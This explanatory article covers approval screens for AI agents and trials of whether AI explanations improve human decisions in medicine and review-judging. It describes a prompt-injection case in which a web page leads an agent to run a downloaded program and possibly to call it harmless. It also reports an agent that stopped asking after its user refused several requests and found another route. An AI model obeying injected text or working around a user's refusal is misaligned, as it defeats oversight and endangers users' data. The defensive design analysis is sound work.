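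Software can also ask users to approve a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Users can more easily compare a plan with what they wanted, but they may also reject one because they prefer another approach, so the difference doesn't measure how well they spot danger. Approving a plan also can't replace all later requests. In the invoice case, the user could approve a sensible plan before the agent read the supplier's note. The software would still need to ask her again when the agent tried to send data that the plan did not include.

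### Rewriting a request to run a command

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file.

Suppose a school secretary asks an agent to list the names on a folder of scanned permission forms. The agent reads a web page that recommends a free program, downloads it and displays "Allow `python3 setup.py`?" She has no way to judge this. A better request would be:

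> Do you want to run a program that the assistant downloaded from the internet? It could read, change or delete any file you can open, including pupil records, and send copies to other people. You asked for "a list of the names on these forms", not a new program. Shortly before making this request, the assistant read a web page recommending the program. The assistant's stated reason for using it is "It reads handwriting more accurately." Neither that claim nor what the program does has been checked. You could only partly undo the effects of running it. A backup from 9:40 today covers the forms folder, but you can't recall copies that have left this computer. You can choose to use no new programs, run this one on a copy of the forms with no access to other files or the internet, or run it with full access.

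She doesn't need to understand Python to see that the program could access far more than the task requires. The second choice lets her continue without accepting that risk.

The software around the model, not the agent, should write most of this screen, and it has to take the facts from its own records. If the web page contained hidden instructions to run the program, it could also include instructions to describe the program as harmless.

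| Fact on the screen | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|
| The exact command and file | The call the agent is trying to make |
| Where the file came from | The download record |
| What the secretary asked for | Her original words |
| What the agent had read | A log of the pages and files it opened |
| What the program could reach | The permissions it would run with |
| What she can undo | The backup system |
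| What nobody has checked | The lack of any scan or review on record |
| Why the agent wants it | The model, labelled as the model's claim |

The software can record which pages the agent read, but it can't prove which one led to the request, so the screen shows only the order of events. The heading uses "run" rather than "install" because the file's name suggests an installer but doesn't prove it is one. For common types of command, fixed wording is safer here than a new summary by the model. The software must also check that the file is still the one the secretary approved before running it, and ask again if it has changed.

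A user's refusal also needs to be clear. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that after he had refused several requests, his agent stopped asking and found another way to continue, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his limits. If a user answers only "Deny", the agent might download a different program instead, whereas "Use no new programs" rules out the whole approach.

Records can have gaps too. With complete records, the software that Hossain and colleagues built to trace where data came from caught 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps, but with partial records it caught only 64%. It therefore reports "unknown" separately from "allowed", and an approval screen should do the same. If the download record is missing, the secretary should see "source unknown", because she might take a blank space to mean there was nothing to report.

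## Testing whether the explanation improves decisions

The approval screen written for the school secretary is accurate and easy to read, but people who see it may not refuse dangerous programs more often. To find out, someone has to compare the decisions people make with the explanation to those they make without it.

### Setting up the test

The tester first defines the decision: what the user can choose, what may be true, and how good or bad each combination is. A nurse using the vancomycin program can give the dose, or hold it and call the doctor, and the patient's kidneys may or may not be able to clear the drug. The hospital has to say how much worse it is to damage the patient's kidneys than to delay treatment. The tester also needs past cases in which experts can establish the right action.

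She then randomly assigns nurses to work on these cases without help, with the recommendation, or with the recommendation and its explanation. She also scores the program alone on the same cases. Another group can see a placebo, which looks like an explanation but has scrambled contents. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such an experiment, in which researchers shuffled the reasons for insulin doses without telling the clinicians. It covered only ten cases.

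The table shows invented results for a program that is right in 85% of real cases. The last column is the average of the other two, weighted 85 to 15.

| Who decides | Right action when the program is right | Right action when the program is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 76% | 56% | 73% |
| Program alone | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Nurses with the recommendation | 94% | 34% | 85% |
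| Nurses with the recommendation and a placebo | 94% | 40% | 86% |
| Nurses with the recommendation and its explanation | 94% | 54% | 88% |

The second row shows that the program alone does as well as the nurses do with its recommendation. Without that row, the hospital would see only that the recommendation improved the nurses' results by 12 points. The explanation adds 3 points, but the placebo adds 1, perhaps because any extra text makes nurses look again, so the explanation's contents account for only 2. The whole improvement comes from cases where the program is wrong, which is where an explanation should help.

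A tester can also show the same person the recommendation and the explanation at different times. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study that did this in stages within one decision, to find out what each changed. This design needs fewer people, because the tester compares each person's answers across the stages. But someone who has already given an answer may defend it, or may improve it by thinking for longer. Separate groups are closer to real use, where everything usually appears at once.

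### How much an explanation could add, and how much it does

A gain of 3 points could be nearly all that any explanation could achieve on this task, or only a small part. Guo and colleagues propose three measures to distinguish these cases in their work on explanations as a means to an end. As before, *R*(*X*) is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees only *X*.

- The *theoretic value* is *R*(all inputs) − *R*(nothing). It is the most that good use of the information could add.
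- The *human-complementary value* is *R*(all inputs) − *R*(people's decisions without the explanation). It is the part of that gain that people haven't already achieved.
- The *behavioral value* is people's average payoff with the explanation minus their average payoff without it.

The theoretic value depends on the task, not the explanation. If the inputs barely help even an ideal decision-maker, there is little point in explaining them.

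The main example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy, an invasive test. Ordering it scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if he doesn't. Not ordering it scores 0.5 either way, because nobody finds out whether he has the disease. A biopsy is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of disease is above 50%.

Suppose 41 of 100 patients have the disease. Medical records divide all 100 into a high-risk group of 30, of whom 27 are ill, and a low-risk group of 70, of whom 14 are ill. The table gives invented results for these patients.

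| Who decides | Biopsies | Patients found to be ill | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal decision-maker with no records | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Doctors without the explanation | 30 | 20 | 55 |
| Doctors with the explanation | 20 | 18 | 58 |
| Ideal decision-maker with all the records | 30 | 27 | 62 |

The theoretic value is 62 − 50 = 12 points per 100 patients, or 0.12 per patient. An ideal decision-maker who saw only the doctors' choices could do no better than copy them, so the human-complementary value is 62 − 55 = 7 points. The behavioral value is 58 − 55 = 3 points. The doctors gained only 3 of the 7 available points with the explanation, so a better explanation, or training in how to use this one, might help further.

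The result also depends on the payoffs. With the explanation, the doctors avoided eight needless biopsies but missed two more ill patients. If missing an illness is more than four times as bad as a needless biopsy, the explanation made their decisions worse. When the payoffs are uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for a wide range of them and reporting the lowest value.

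Guo and colleagues applied the method to real hospital records and estimated a theoretic value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without any information. They also tested four kinds of explanation of a model that read chest X-rays. Two scored parts of the image, and two showed a similar earlier patient. By themselves, the similar patients were more informative than the image scores, but all four kinds of explanation conveyed far less than the full records. A doctor would still have to get most of the benefit from the records, perhaps using the explanation as a guide.

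The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the decisions made without an explanation used hardly any of the available information. However, the researchers simulated those decisions by applying a rule to radiologists' reports, so the figure doesn't show how much real doctors overlook. They did not measure a behavioral value for this example.

### Why an ideal user gains nothing

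Suppose 50 patients have identical records and 20 of them are ill. The model uses only the records, so it gives all 50 the same prediction. The program calculates the explanation from the record and the prediction, so all 50 also get the same explanation. An ideal doctor already knows that 40% of patients with this record are ill. She can't learn from the explanation which 20 are ill, so her estimate of each patient's risk stays at 40%.

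Guo and colleagues prove the general result using a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing information can't make it more informative. The model's prediction is also worthless to this doctor, because it comes from inputs she can see and interpret perfectly.

A real user may miss or misread some of the inputs, and an explanation can help if it is easier to interpret than the record. Or she may judge the risk correctly but choose carelessly because she is tired or rushed. An explanation can then help her recognize whether the recommendation is likely to be right.

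In all these cases, the user needs some knowledge of her own. A list of influential inputs is useless to someone who doesn't know how those inputs relate to the disease. She would instead need a direct statement, such as the probability that the recommendation is right.

### Hotel reviews and book reviews

Guo and colleagues used their measures to reanalyse two earlier experiments, including the one with fake hotel reviews, in which even random highlighting helped. The table shows how precise the estimated gains are, with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

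| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting words that influenced the model | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Showing similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Highlighting random words | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

The intervals overlap so much that real highlighting may be no better than random highlighting. Without the placebo in the third row, the researchers could easily have credited the whole 10-point gain to the model's reasons. People without an explanation had achieved only about a fifth of the theoretic value, so they had plenty of room to improve.

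In the other experiment, from *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative, with help from a model about as accurate as they were. Some saw the words that supported the model's answer, some saw words supporting both possible answers, and some saw explanations written by experts. Others saw explanations that switched between supporting one answer and supporting both.

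Compared with showing only the model's confidence, these explanations changed accuracy by 0 to 0.01 for books and by −0.02 to 0 for beers. Bansal and colleagues found that people did better with the model's help than without it, but explanations mainly made them accept its answers more often, whether right or wrong.

In the reanalysis, almost all of the explanations contained only information that people were already using in their decisions. Most readers can already tell whether a review is positive. Guo and colleagues say that their method would have predicted the failure before the experiment, though they knew the result when they applied it. To use the method in advance, a developer could ask a small group to make the decisions without explanations, then build explanations only for tasks where that group leaves information unused.

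### The wider evidence

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

People with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. That shortfall was slightly larger, 0.27, when people chose from a fixed set of options, as most users of recommendations do. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because the researchers found signs that experiments with positive results were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

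Neither explaining the AI's recommendations nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give these features less attention, but that may go too far. The analysis mostly compares different experiments, which also differed in their tasks and participants. An average near zero can also result from some explanations helping and others doing harm. And the analysis covers few explanations written by language models.

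Trials that compare the same recommendation with and without an explanation are a more direct test. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found a low risk of bias in only eight studies (15.7%). In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, then with both the prediction and a heat map. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists assessed possible skin cancers and saw explanations modelled on a dermatologist's reasons.

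Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the effects of harmful advice in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). In a randomized trial, 457 hospital clinicians judged whether patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI models advising them were deliberately biased, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing what had influenced the model.

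| Clinicians | Accuracy alone | With the recommendation | With the recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Dermatologists | n/a | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Hospital clinicians, ordinary model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Hospital clinicians, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The dermatologists' average gain from explanations was statistically significant, but 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. Neither the neurosurgeons' gain nor the clinicians' small recovery with the biased model was significant. Even with explanations, the biased model left clinicians about nine points worse off than having no AI. A heat map can show that a model relied on the wrong part of an image, but most of these clinicians did not use it to reject the model's advice.

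Explanations seemed to improve decisions much more in a trial by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In it, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, most of them with advice from the language model GPT-4. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation, and 12.2 points more often than those without help.

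However, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning also had better advice. They still did better after an adjustment for whether the advice was correct. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which every version of the advice was equally right or wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference. That comparison left out many of the cases in which help mattered most, so it doesn't settle whether the reasoning itself helped.

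Spitzer and colleagues' separate scores for right and wrong diagnoses give little support for their view that the reasoning helped radiologists detect the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw only a diagnosis. The difference was clearer for right diagnoses, which they followed 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 81% to 90%. The reasoning did look much safer than a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications. Radiologists who saw the list followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time, perhaps because five options made the list seem complete.

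Two other experiments show why separate scores matter. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI combined its advice into one recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it split the advice into parts. But their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell the two apart. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model led people to rely on predictions more. Much of the increase was in reliance on wrong predictions, and accuracy did not meaningfully change.

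### Why the results differ

Whether an explanation improves decisions depends partly on how hard the task is for the user, because an explanation can add little when people already do well alone. In a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced overreliance when mazes were difficult but not when they were easy. Explanations also helped people detect fake hotel reviews, but not judge the tone of a book review.

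People's skill relative to the machine also matters, because they have to know when to overrule it. Vaccaro and colleagues describe three tasks that one research team ran with the same design and an AI that was equally accurate on each. Two of the tasks had opposite results.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

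The people who knew birds improved on the AI's results by 17 points, while those judging hotel reviews made its results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. The same pattern appeared across the meta-analysis: when people alone were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

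The user's existing knowledge can matter even more than her skill. In the house-price experiment by Guo and colleagues, highlighting helped only when the model had information that participants couldn't use themselves. If the machine relies on the same evidence as the user, she learns little from its agreement, but she may not realize this.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* studies *correlation neglect*, the mistake of treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only the doctor assesses a patient and flags him, the probability that he is ill is 6.5%. If the AI also flags him, and its evidence is independent of hers, the probability rises to 83.1%. But if the AI has only read the doctor's notes and repeated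 her conclusion, its flag adds no information and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who doesn't know what the AI read could mistake its flag for independent evidence and start a dangerous treatment.

The paper then examines when advice helps a person who makes this mistake. In its model, the user and the AI each estimate an unknown quantity by averaging noisy pieces of evidence, some of which they have in common. The *overlap* is the fraction of the AI's evidence that the user already has. The user weights the two averages as though there were no overlap, so she counts the shared evidence twice.

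Suppose a doctor has 40 equally reliable readings and no other knowledge, and the AI shares three quarters of its readings with her. The table gives the average squared error, scaled so that the doctor's error without the AI is 100.

| Readings the AI has | Shared with the doctor | AI alone | Doctor with AI, counting shared readings twice | Doctor with AI, counting each reading once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
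| 16 | 12 | 250 | 102 | 91 |
| 32 | 24 | 125 | 93 | 83 |
| 52 | 39 | 77 | 80 | 75 |

In the first row, the AI gives the doctor four new readings, but she counts twelve old ones twice. The double counting hurts more than the new readings help, so she would be better off without the advice. In the second row, the new information outweighs the double counting, and she does better than either she or the AI would alone. In the third, the AI is so well informed that her double counting makes her estimate worse than the AI's own. If she counted each reading once, the advice would help her in all three cases.

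In this model, advice always helps if less than half of the AI's evidence is already known to the user. Above that, a weak AI does harm. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H and τ_A the precision of the user's and the AI's evidence, and λ the overlap. When λ is more than one half, advice helps only if

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

For the doctor, this means the AI needs more than 40 × 0.5 = 20 readings. The second AI in the table meets this requirement, but the first does not.

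The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment, and the overlap between the AI's information and the user's is hard to measure in practice. But its theory would explain why the same kind of help works in one hospital department and fails in another. The paper suggests that an interface could use the explanation to separate what is new in the AI's information from what the user already has. If the nurse with the vomiting patient read "This estimate already includes the blood test you ordered this morning", she would know not to reduce the dose a second time for the same dehydration. She would have to work that out herself from a list of the most influential inputs.

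### Tests that mislead

Many evaluations measure something easier than decisions, most often whether users say they trust the system. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, an AI's predictions raised clinicians' average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations raised their trust and confidence but did not significantly change their accuracy further, so a developer who had measured only trust would have concluded that the explanations worked.

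More trust is an improvement only if the user was trusting the system too little. Ratings of helpfulness may also fail to reflect how good the user's decisions are. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists rated different forms of advice similarly, although their accuracy with each form was quite different.

Another substitute is to ask people to predict what the model will recommend. This tests whether they understand the model, but a user can understand a model and still follow its mistakes. Suppose the vancomycin program has read a weight in pounds as kilograms. A nurse who predicts that it will double the dose passes the test, but she might still give the drug. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment-price experiment, people got better at predicting a model without getting better at correcting it.

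A 2020 study led by Zana Buçinca, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, compared tests of how well people predict an AI's answers with actual decisions. People's scores on the prediction tests with each kind of explanation did not indicate how well they would decide with it, and neither did their ratings of trust and preference.

Even a test of real decisions can mislead if the machine makes too few errors in it. Suppose people choose between two options and accept 80% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones. A persuasive explanation raises both rates by 10 points, so they agree more often but reject fewer errors. The explanation's apparent benefit therefore depends on how many of the machine's errors are among the cases the tester chose.

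| Right recommendations in the test | Accuracy without the explanation | Accuracy with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| 85% | 75.5% | 82.5% | 7 points |
| 50% | 65% | 65% | none |

Accuracy rises by 7 points in the middle row, but an instruction to accept every recommendation would raise it further, to 85%, without any explanation. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the advice was correct, as in the top row, to keep the study short. The researchers acknowledged that wrong advice could have had a different effect. Their result can't show whether the explanations would help clinicians catch a mistake.

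Using a realistic share of errors doesn't fully solve the problem. If a model is right 95% of the time and 50 people judge 20 cases each, only about 50 of their 1,000 decisions involve a wrong recommendation. If people accept half of those, the margin of error on that rate is about 14 percentage points, which is too large to detect most of the differences found in these trials.

The tester therefore has to include extra errors, then weight the two rates by the model's real accuracy, as in the vancomycin table. People may become more suspicious when they see many mistakes, so she should also test a smaller group on cases with errors at the normal rate. That group will see too few errors to show how well people catch them, but it can show whether people accept more correct recommendations when mistakes are rare.
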